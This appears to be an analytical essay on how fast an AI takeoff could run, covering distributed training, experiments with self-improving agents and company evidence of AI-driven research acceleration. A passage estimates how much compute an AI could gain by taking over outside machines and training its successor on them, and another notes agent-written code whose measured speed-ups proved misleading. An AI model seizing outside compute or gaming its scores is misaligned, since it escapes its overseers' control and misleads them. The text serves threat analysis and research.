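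Engineers have greatly reduced the need for fast links between training sites. Each site can train on its own for many steps before sharing changes to the model's weights, and can send only the largest changes, in rounded form. Lidin and colleagues trained a 72-billion-weight model this way over ordinary internet connections, with up to 20 participants at once. Each participant trained for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging changes that had been compressed more than 146-fold, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. The model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a data centre in 2023 on almost twice as much text.

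If the time per exchange grew in proportion to model size, the same method would cut the communication time for DeepSeek-V3 from thousands of years to about two months. But each participant would need more than 50 B200s to hold the entire model in memory. Even for the 72-billion-weight model, Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight. The method links small clusters of expensive chips, and home computers would have too little memory to take part.

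Avraham and colleagues got round the memory limit by splitting the model into seven stages, so that each computer held only one. Over 40 days, 330 computers, most of them with consumer graphics chips, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. Computers joined 669 times and left 607 times. For the same nominal computing power, the network processed 63% as much text as data-centre chips would have. However, the model was small, and its training text was less than 3% of the amount planned for Open Athena's model.

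Large companies can use the same methods to link their own data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States over links of two to five gigabits a second. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method cut the bandwidth needed from 198 gigabits a second to 0.84. A 100-gigabit line would therefore be more than enough to link a few large sites, and the sites would be scarcer than the bandwidth.

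Spreading training across many sites also lowers the quality of the result. Epoch AI notes that moving from one site to eight can do as much harm as cutting compute 1.5-fold. If this trend continued, training across 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single cluster to get the same result. At the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest runs in data centres. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading companies, so at those rates they would take years to catch up.

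### Running copies on scattered computers

Running copies of a finished model is much easier to spread across many computers than training one. Each copy needs enough memory for the weights, but the copies do not have to synchronize billions of numbers after every step. They can work on separate problems and exchange results as text. A home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second could carry almost two million tokens a second, far more than any one copy writes.

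In INTELLECT-2, many scattered computers ran copies of the model to attempt problems, and a smaller group used those attempts to train it. The copies could be a few training steps out of date, so a slow connection did not hold up the training. An AI with access to many outside machines could similarly use them to attempt problems or run small experiments while it trained its successor on a proper cluster.

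More copies would help little, however, if chips for large experiments are what research lacks.

### How many other machines there are

The world's supply of AI chips limits this route. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 10–15% of the AI compute in operation worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Using every AI chip in the world would therefore have given OpenAI only about seven to ten times as much compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, an older NVIDIA chip, and Anthropic's at 1.2 million. If the world had the equivalent of around 16 million H100s in operation, Anthropic could have increased its compute about 13-fold.

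No AI could get all of these chips without somebody noticing, since nearly all of them have paying users. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Everyone else's chips combined came to less than three times what OpenAI was using.

These estimates leave out most home computers, which are numerous but weak. The largest volunteer computing project so far, folding@home, simulated how proteins move on computers lent by the public. At its peak it was faster than the world's top 500 supercomputers combined, but it had less than 1% of the throughput that Epoch AI estimates for one leading AI data centre in 2025.

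An AI that started on a few hundred chips could multiply its compute many thousandfold before it reached these limits, but it would only be catching up with what the leading companies' AIs had from the start. If the first human-level AI belongs to one of those companies, as seems likely given how much compute they use, outside machines could increase its compute at most about tenfold, and probably much less.

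### Experiments in the world

Some researchers think that neither text nor chips would be enough. Michael Littman, a computer scientist who studies how machines learn by trial and error, told Kruel in *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI* that intelligence involves experimenting with the world to see what works, and that no amount of introspection can replace this. He called simulations and theories "excellent for proposing possible solutions but not sufficient to evaluate them". Because experiments take time, he gave an AI almost no chance of becoming superintelligent within days.

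A commenter on the interview objected that an AI with enough computing power could work out the laws of physics from very little data, and that some engineering problems, such as predicting how a protein folds, can already be solved by calculation. Another replied that an AI could not learn from the laws of physics which bacteria live in the soil or which chemicals are available. To derive those facts from first principles, it would have to recreate the evolution of life on Earth. This reply seems right, because many facts about the world are accidents of history that somebody has to observe rather than calculate.

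How much real-world testing slows an AI depends on the subject. In biology, experiments have to wait for cells to grow, and a trial that measures five-year survival takes five years. Running a thousand experiments at once helps only if they don't depend on each other's results. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a laboratory delivers custom DNA in 72 hours. Even if testing the DNA took no time, an AI could complete only about 120 rounds a year, one after another. Choosing better experiments would reduce the number of rounds needed, which could save years in a research programme that now takes decades.

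Robotics is easier to speed up. A thousand robots can gather as much experience in an hour as one robot gathers in six weeks, although someone has to build them first. Simulated robots can practise faster still, but a simulation may get friction or the feel of soft objects slightly wrong, and engineers discover such errors only by testing what the simulated robots learned on a real machine.

An AI could test its predictions about people on past elections or product launches, provided that the results were not in its training data. To test predictions about future events, it would have to wait for them to happen, and people may behave differently once they know that an AI is trying to predict or influence them. With an internet connection, it could talk to a million people at once and learn from their replies within minutes, but it would still have to wait a year to find out whether its advice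 had made their lives better a year later.

Littman's argument is weakest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check much of the work. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes how fast AI has advanced in mathematics.

In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. This progress did not have to wait for laboratory work. But it took three years and many new models, so it is better evidence about how fast a field can advance when its answers can be checked than about how fast one AI can improve itself.

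Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that current AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models smarter. His example is the Transformer, which researchers could arguably have invented two years earlier because they already had its main ideas. If many useful methods are like this, a persistent AI could find them by combining known ideas and testing the results.

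AI research therefore avoids most of the delay Littman had in mind, although testing a new training method can take far longer than checking a proof. An AI improving its own software would mostly be waiting for chips.

Late in the takeoff, the AI would again have to wait for real-world tests, because a superintelligence must excel at subjects such as medicine, engineering and politics. An AI might become superhuman at mathematics and programming first and still lack the practical knowledge that comes from trying things. It might learn so well from existing records that it needed far fewer experiments than people do, but nobody could confirm this in biology without running some.

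### How much a takeoff could speed up

Of the three kinds of access, only access to other machines could speed up the software loop by a large factor, and the limit for a leading company is about tenfold. Ten times the compute could make research nearly ten times as fast if chips for experiments were the main constraint and the new chips were as useful as the old. If the extra machines could only run more copies of the AI, Davidson and Houlden's median assumption about parallel labour implies that research would go about twice as fast. In these two cases, a takeoff that would otherwise last two years would last about ten weeks or a year, respectively. Finishing it in a day would require a speed-up of more than 700 times.

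More text would save a leading AI little time, because its developers already have far more than they can quickly train on. Access to laboratories and people would matter most to an AI that had none, because there are some things it couldn't learn by thinking alone. It could then begin the experiments needed to learn them, but many would still take weeks or years to finish.

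## Experiments with AI systems that improve themselves

Researchers have built programs that rewrite parts of themselves, and some have become much better at their tasks. The results bear on the assumptions that growth models require about how long a round of self-improvement takes and whether a system that has improved itself is better at finding the next improvement.

### Rewriting only after proof

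The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the most demanding design in *Gödel Machines* (2003). A Gödel machine is a program that works on a task while it searches for ways to rewrite itself. Its starting software includes axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and its goal, which is usually to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime. For each candidate rewrite, the machine looks for a proof that

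expected future reward if it rewrites itself now > expected future reward if it keeps searching

When Schmidhuber's Gödel machine finds a proof that rewriting its program has higher expected utility than continuing to search, it carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs. The expected utility of continuing to search accounts for every better rewrite the machine might find later, so the proof also shows that waiting would not be better. Schmidhuber could therefore prove that each rewrite is the best available, given the axioms and the original search method.

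Finding the proofs is difficult. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must miss some real improvements because it cannot prove they would help. The time needed to search for proofs is a bigger practical problem. The initial search runs many small proof-writing programs and gives shorter ones more time. If the programming language has 64 equally likely instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁶, and the search could need about 10³⁶ times as many steps as that program. At a billion billion steps a second, this would take about 40 billion years even if the program finished in one step.

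Modern AI adds another obstacle, because nobody can write axioms that predict how a language model will respond to a change. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The effect depends on how the model was trained, even if the tool seems certain to help, and a tool that works well in one setting can confuse the agent in another. The Gödel machine has remained theoretical, although Schmidhuber cited it in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (2011) when he told Kruel that a rise from human-level AI to superintelligence within hours or days was likely in the next few decades.

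### Replacing proof with tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the idea of a program that edits itself, but tests each change instead of proving that it will help. It started with a simple coding agent consisting of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a scaffold that let it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system chose an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few working descendants. A second model read the record of a task that agent had failed and proposed a general improvement. The agent then wrote the change into its own scaffold, and the system tested the new version on programming tasks. Every version that could still edit code went into the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent, because later changes might build on it.

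After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Roughly $14,000 of that was spent testing the 41 or so new versions that worked, out of 80, at about $350 per version for 60 tasks.

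The agents learned to view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. These changes also helped a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19% of tasks with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the final one. But the system could not change the underlying model or the procedure that chose which agents to develop.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, improves other programs. A language model proposes changes to an algorithm, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) classifies AlphaEvolve as improving its outputs, not itself. Those outputs can still speed up AI development. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one important computation in its Gemini models 23%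 faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

Later systems can change more of themselves. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the human-written procedure used to diagnose their failures. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, put this procedure inside the agent's editable code, so an agent could also rewrite how it looked for improvements. The language model again stayed fixed. After 100 rounds, the typical run's best agent predicted with 71% accuracy whether a conference had accepted a paper, up from 0% at the start. The first agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so these figures exaggerate the gain. On a second task, designing rewards to train a simulated robot, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372.

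In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe AIDE², a system built by the company Weco AI in which one AI research agent repeatedly rewrites the scaffold of another. Each new version got the same budget for tasks such as training a model or designing an algorithm, and the researchers scored its work on data it had not seen. In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, raising the average score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final version also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four other benchmarks.

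The comparison of eight days with two years is too favourable to the AI, because the run started from a simplified version of an agent that people had designed, and the engineers' own agent did the rewriting.

MetaRSI-v1 can create training data and adjust a model's weights as well as edit its scaffold. In *MetaRSI / RSI2*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran it on the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which diagnosed its own failures and proposed its own changes. They divided the work into terms with equal budgets. After one term, the model's average score on four tests of coding, science and mathematics had risen by 10.9 points. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, it solved 19.5%, up from 10.3%. The weight changes were small adjustments to a finished model, far short of training a new one.

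### Whether better agents make better improvers

All of these systems got better at their tasks, but takeoff speed depends on whether they also got better at improving themselves. Researchers can test this by having the original and modified versions of an improver each work on the same starting system, then comparing the results.

| System | Measure | Original improver | Changed improver |
|---|---|---|---|
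| Darwin Gödel Machine | Best SWE-bench score after 80 rounds | 39% | 50% |
| Hyperagents | Robot reward design after 100 rounds | 0.213 | 0.372 |
| MetaRSI-v1 | Average gain in the second term | 4.9 points | 7.2 points |
| AIDE² | Average score after 50 rounds | 0.782 | 0.780 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's advantage is hard to interpret because the budgets were unequal. Its run cost about $22,000, while the run in which the original agent did all the editing cost about $10,000. When agents edited themselves, more of the new versions could also still edit code (51.3%, compared with 32.5%). Over 80 rounds, that gives about 41 working versions instead of 26, so the system had more candidates to choose from.

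*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) reanalysed the public logs and found no sign that better agents made better edits. A typical edit in the SWE-bench run fixed about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. Reading about a particular failure did not seem to help agents fix it. Of the 145 edits that could be checked, 12 fixed the failure that had prompted them, while about 16 would have done so by chance.

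He then simulated the run with edits that were as likely to do harm as good, keeping the system's rules for choosing agents. The best simulated score was typically 51%, and the real system reached 50%. The simulation shows that the score can rise without any growth in skill at self-improvement, but it does not prove that the real edits were random. An edit that helps with every kind of failure would not stand out as fixing the one it targeted, and in separate experiments one small model did use feedback about particular failures. If skill at self-improvement doesn't grow, the loop speeds up only if it can produce and test more versions, which takes money and compute.

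Better predictions could make each test more useful. In *Predict Before You Modify*, Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026) extended the Hyperagents design so that the system predicts which tasks a change will affect before running the tests, then learns from its errors. The extended system's average performance over the generations was up to 46% higher than that of Hyperagents, and it still did better when both systems used the same number of tokens.

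Hyperagents also tested whether skill at improvement carries over to a new subject. The researchers took agents that had developed by working on paper review and the design of robot rewards, froze their improvement procedures, and had them build agents to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 rounds, the original improver typically achieved no gain, while the transferred improvers achieved large gains. This is good evidence that the transferred improvers had learned something general. However, the first grading agent scored zero because of the format of its answers, so they may have partly learned how to fix such basic faults.

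*SelfSearch* (2026), a similar experiment on SWE-bench, found a smaller effect. Keeping the improver fixed lowered the average success rate by 1.7 percentage points with one model and 2.9 with another. One line of agents did slightly better with the fixed improver.

AIDE² is the closest test of the loop that matters for takeoff, because its agents do AI research. Srikanth and colleagues took the best agent from the first 50 rounds and had it do the rewriting in place of the engineers' agent. They call this an ignition test, because progress can accelerate only if the new agent runs the loop better than the agent that produced it. The average results were almost identical, but the new agent approached its final score after about 20 rounds, compared with about 40 for the engineers' agent. That would be an important gain in speed if it held up. The researchers call the result inconclusive because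 they did only three runs with each agent, and more would have cost too much.

An agent's own score may also be a poor guide to how well its descendants will perform. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), therefore chooses agents by the success of all their descendants. Its designers proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew this success exactly could do everything a Gödel machine can. In practice, the system has to estimate it by building and testing descendants, which again takes computing power.

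### How fast the loops run and where they slow down

MetaRSI-v1 has the clearest record over several terms. With a changing improver, the average gain fell from 7.2 points in the second term to 1.4 in the fifth. With the original improver, it fell from 4.9 to 0.7. Changing the improver raised the total gain over five terms from 20.7 to 26.2 points but didn't stop the decline. If gains kept shrinking at the same average rate, the run with the changing improver would add only about two more points, however long it continued.

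Some of this slowdown could come from the scale, since no score can exceed 100%. Tan and colleagues also ran the system on six leading models that could change only their scaffolds. Their average score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 80.0% to 91.3% over three terms. But progress also slowed when measured by the share of remaining failures that each term removed, which was 37% in the first term, 22% in the second and 12% in the third.

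Tan and colleagues describe such a loop as an amplifier that makes better use of abilities the model already has, but needs new knowledge to come from outside. This fits Ord's expectation that gains from redesigning a scaffold would soon run out unless the model inside changed. None of these experiments included training a new model, so they don't show that gains would also run out for an AI company that trains one in each generation.

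The experiments show that software can complete a round of self-modification in hours. AIDE² tried a rewrite about every two hours, and the Darwin Gödel Machine produced a new version about every four. But AIDE² kept fewer than one rewrite a day. It accepted the 2nd, 6th, 28th, 39th, 47th, 63rd and 85th attempts, with no sign that successes came faster as the agent improved. Running more tests in parallel could shorten the process if the system had enough compute.

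All of these systems also need a quick way to tell whether a change has helped. Tan and colleagues found that 69% of 45 recent self-improving systems relied on answers that a machine could check, such as software tests. In a wider count covering 22 fields, 53 of 55 self-improvement loops used tests, simulations or attempts to reproduce a known result. Eight fields had no such loop. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how fast an AI could improve at law, history or laboratory work, where checking an answer may take an expert or a physical experiment.

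Even automatic scores can mislead. Srikanth and colleagues had their agents write faster code for graphics chips and measured its speed in isolation, then put the code into real training programs to see whether the gain remained. The original agent produced misleading gains in 55% of cases and the final one in 32%, although the system had not selected for this improvement. An AI that built on such results without checking them would still sometimes treat a higher score as a research advance when it wasn't one.

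Liu and colleagues conclude that a better agent is not necessarily better at making further improvements, and that getting better at this over a few generations does not imply lasting acceleration. Later rounds may also take more time or compute. To measure acceleration, researchers would have to track the size of each generation's gain together with the time and compute it required.

### AI against human researchers and developers

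Another way to study the loop is to measure how well AI does the research that people do now. METR's RE-Bench (2024) gave AI agents and human experts the same machine-learning engineering problems and the same amount of time. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents.

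Models have improved greatly since then, so people probably now need much more than eight hours to overtake them. The result still shows that comparing AI with people at a single time limit can mislead. An AI that does better when both have two hours may do worse on a project lasting months, and developing a new generation of models involves many such projects.

Scores on set problems also do not measure how much AI speeds up people's ordinary work. METR tested this in 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on open-source software they knew well. It randomly allowed or forbade AI for each of 246 tasks. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

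That result applies to tools from early 2025, and METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, suggested that AI now saved time. Developers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, although both estimates were consistent with no effect. The follow-up probably underestimated the benefit because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks they expected it to help with most.

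The developers in the original 2025 trial were wrong about the direction of the effect even after finishing the work, which is a reason to be cautious about self-reports. That includes the survey of Anthropic's engineers that Cunningham and colleagues used. Those engineers had much better tools than the developers in the trial and may well have become faster, but a survey cannot establish by how much.

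## What AI companies' records show about acceleration

AI companies can observe the self-improvement loop much more closely than outside researchers can, because they use their models in their own research and know how good the next ones are before releasing them. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published some of their records.

Many of the published figures measure how much the companies use AI, not how much faster their models improved. By mid-2026, Anthropic's engineers were each adding eight times as much code as in 2021–2025, though Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Patel reports that Claude "led" more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Over the summer, the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most increased their use of AI agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000.

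In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that employees typically thought AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that Anthropic's reported fourfold gain, taken literally, would mean AI was as useful as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, which it calls very unlikely.

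### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR therefore examined how quickly the models themselves were improving. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small team worked at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

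The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

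The scores of newer, unreleased internal models don't fit a pattern of one jump in progress with the same rate before and after. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could be read as showing that pattern, with the jump coming when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although some researchers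 saw early signs that it soon might. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. They also cover METR's reasons for crediting most of the acceleration to AI, so readers have to trust METR much more for the 80% figure than for the 1.9. METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, even when seen in full.

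METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Models already answer nearly every question correctly on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, so their scores have little room to improve. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes a measure that doesn't depend on test questions. The post, published on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, includes the company's measurements going back to GPT-3.5.

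Pretraining is the long first stage of training, and pretraining loss measures how badly the model then predicts text that it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token, researchers record *p*, the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. They then average the negative logarithms over all *N* tokens:

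loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 in one place and 0.25 in the next, the two terms are 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is their average, 1.04. OpenAI calls this loss log-perplexity and measured it on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these losses, the three models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. A modest improvement in prediction can therefore accompany a large change in what a model can do.

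In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the recorded losses and found a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast.

The sevenfold ratio is so high partly because it compares 2026 with a period when OpenAI's models improved mainly through reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which they practise tasks and learn from the results. It does not mean that the models were improving seven times as fast overall. During that earlier period, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 almost three years later, loss barely changed (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). GPT-4o and o3, for example, had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149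 (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026).

There are also doubts about the measurements. OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small, and Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024. If a new tokenizer splits a text into 90 tokens instead of 100, a model that predicts the text equally well will have a loss of 1.0 per token instead of 0.9. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the chart understates progress before 2026 and exaggerates the later acceleration. The 2024 change would not explain why loss fell so quickly during 2026, though another tokenizer change might.

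### More compute, better data or ideas from AI

A company can lower loss without any new ideas by training a bigger model for longer. GPT-4.5 was unusually large for its time, and its loss was similar to that of the later GPT-5.5. So part of the fall in 2026 could come from OpenAI putting more compute into pretraining again after several years of concentrating on reinforcement learning. Raschka wanted to see the same chart plotted against training compute, which would help to show how much of the fall came from extra compute.

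The same explanation had seemed plausible for Anthropic. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Claude Mythos Preview might have used more compute than the trend implied, in which case progress could later slow again. METR's finding on training compute is evidence against extra compute explaining the whole period. No outside group has published a comparable check on OpenAI.

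Better training data is another possible cause. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Patel and Han judged the models on ten fairly easy tests, so the split could be different for the largest models. OpenAI's chart has another problem because it measures loss on code. Training on a larger share of code would lower that loss even if the model got no better at anything else.

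The important question for takeoff is whether AI produced the improvements. Gains from compute and data could also be partly due to AI, since an AI might find a better way to filter text or use the same chips more efficiently. But OpenAI's record does not show how much of the fall came from AI's ideas. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. This suggests that OpenAI expects AI's largest contributions to pretraining to come later.

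### Why a doubled pace is not yet an intelligence explosion

Suppose a company's AI models have been gaining 10 points a year on some scale of ability, and AI tools double that pace, so the models gain 20 points in the first year with the tools. Later progress depends on whether the speed-up lasts and whether it leads to another. The table shows how many months each further gain of 20 points would take.

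| What happens after the first year | First 20 points | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speed-up fades and the old pace returns | 12 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 84 |
| The speed-up lasts but does not grow | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 |
| Every 20 points doubles the pace again | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 22.5 |

Only the last row describes an intelligence explosion, but all three cases look the same in the first year. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers about one year of faster progress, so it can't show which case applies. Researchers would have to see whether the pace rises again and whether AI causes the rise.

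AI progress has sped up before without starting an intelligence explosion. Epoch AI found that progress clearly accelerated on several measures around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. A new training method can speed up progress while companies exploit it, without making the next method easier to find. METR's baseline period began in March 2024, so it already includes much of that faster progress.

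Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that the doubling implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Models improve through both larger training runs and better algorithms. If each used to supply half of the progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally in finding those algorithms, and compute for experiments hasn't increased, labour must rise ninefold (three squared).

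Cotra's range for this step is four to nine times, because the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. She raises the estimate to perhaps ten because faster progress has already used up some of the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar gain of about 12 times, though such reports have been unreliable. The estimate also depends on how well labour can replace compute. With the formula from the compute debate and a ρ of −0.4, making algorithms improve three times as fast would take about 22 times as much labour instead of nine.

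If ideas get harder to find as research advances, a fixed amount of extra help from AI produces a speed-up that fades. Anthropic could keep up its doubled pace only if AI's contribution kept growing or the company added compute faster. A doubled pace that lasted several years would therefore be evidence that the feedback loop was strengthening. Cotra thinks the gains could compound very quickly, and several forecasters brought their dates forward after METR's report.

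### The sceptics' claims after November

In September 2026, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI was helping to improve itself but that the feedback loop was far too weak to run away. He estimated that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger even to sustain itself. He also argued that benchmarks make AI research look easier than it is, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that there were no signs of acceleration.

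The November data has since contradicted the last of these claims. Even the estimate of 1.4 that includes all developers is an acceleration, and OpenAI's loss was also falling faster. Naam's narrower point, that nobody has observed runaway acceleration, is still correct.

The estimate of the loop's strength is harder to judge. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop had about three-fifths of the strength it needed, so it would have to become only about 1.7 times as strong. In growth models of this kind, a loop with a fraction *g* of the necessary strength eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − *g*). Naam's figures correspond to a *g* of 0.1 to 0.2, which would raise the pace by 11–25%.

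METR's central estimates imply a larger effect, with AI raising Anthropic's pace from about 1.2 times its old level to 2 times, an increase of two-thirds. That would mean a *g* of 0.4 if the new pace were permanent. But a temporary burst can exceed the long-run effect, and METR's lower figure of 1.3 would mean AI had added only about 23%, which is within Naam's range. The November evidence therefore makes Naam's estimate less likely but doesn't rule it out.

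Naam's warning about benchmarks also holds, since METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and was unsure how closely that progress matched wider ability. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports early evidence from InnovationEval, a new Epoch AI test, that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D. Naam's claim that better AI may be needed just to maintain the pace of progress is close to Cotra's argument, but Naam treats it as a reason to expect a slowdown, while Cotra infers that AI must already be contributing a great deal.

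*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 30 November 2025) made the stronger claim that there was no evidence of an intelligence explosion, and illustrated it with a chart on which loss fell along a smooth trend. But El Louadi calculated the line labelled as observed instead of measuring models' losses. The calculation applied a scaling law, an equation relating compute to loss, to the growth in training compute. A line calculated this way cannot show an acceleration caused by better algorithms or data, even if one is happening.

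OpenAI's measured losses show a break about three months after the paper's date. They also suggest that El Louadi was right about the preceding years, but only in that OpenAI's pretraining was not accelerating. METR's finding on compute contradicts the paper's related claim that better performance still depended entirely on how many resources people allocated.

El Louadi also cited diminishing returns. Yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, shrank from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. This is weak evidence, because gains on any test must shrink as scores approach 100%. The paper's observation that people still produced the major advances has held up better. According to METR, people remained essential to the most important parts of model training in October 2026.

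### Whether lower loss is the right target

Some critics doubt that AI can automate research by improving a number such as pretraining loss. One of them, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work is finding measures of intelligence that an AI can improve without exploiting their flaws. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replied that loss on unseen text is the basis of progress in pretraining and is extremely easy to check. Researchers could add other measures, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. Patel also argued that good methods tend to work on new tasks. For example, researchers invented the Transformer for translation, and it also worked for predicting text and generating images.

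This reply is convincing for pretraining but less so for AI research as a whole. The step from GPT-4o to o3 was a large advance that did not show up in pretraining loss. An AI rewarded only for lowering that loss would have had no reason to discover it.

Wu also objected that automation alone would not produce better data. Patel answered that public training data has improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text, and that machine-learning researchers can make both improvements without being experts in other subjects. If that is also true inside the companies, AI could take over the work that produced most of the gains in Patel and Han's experiments.

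Another reader said AI was not bringing such gains in an ordinary job. Patel agreed that current models are worse than people at almost everything, but expects narrow skill at AI research to produce models with much broader abilities. The November data are no test of this prediction, because both companies' measures come from tasks or text that are easy to score.

### People in the loop and companies' interests

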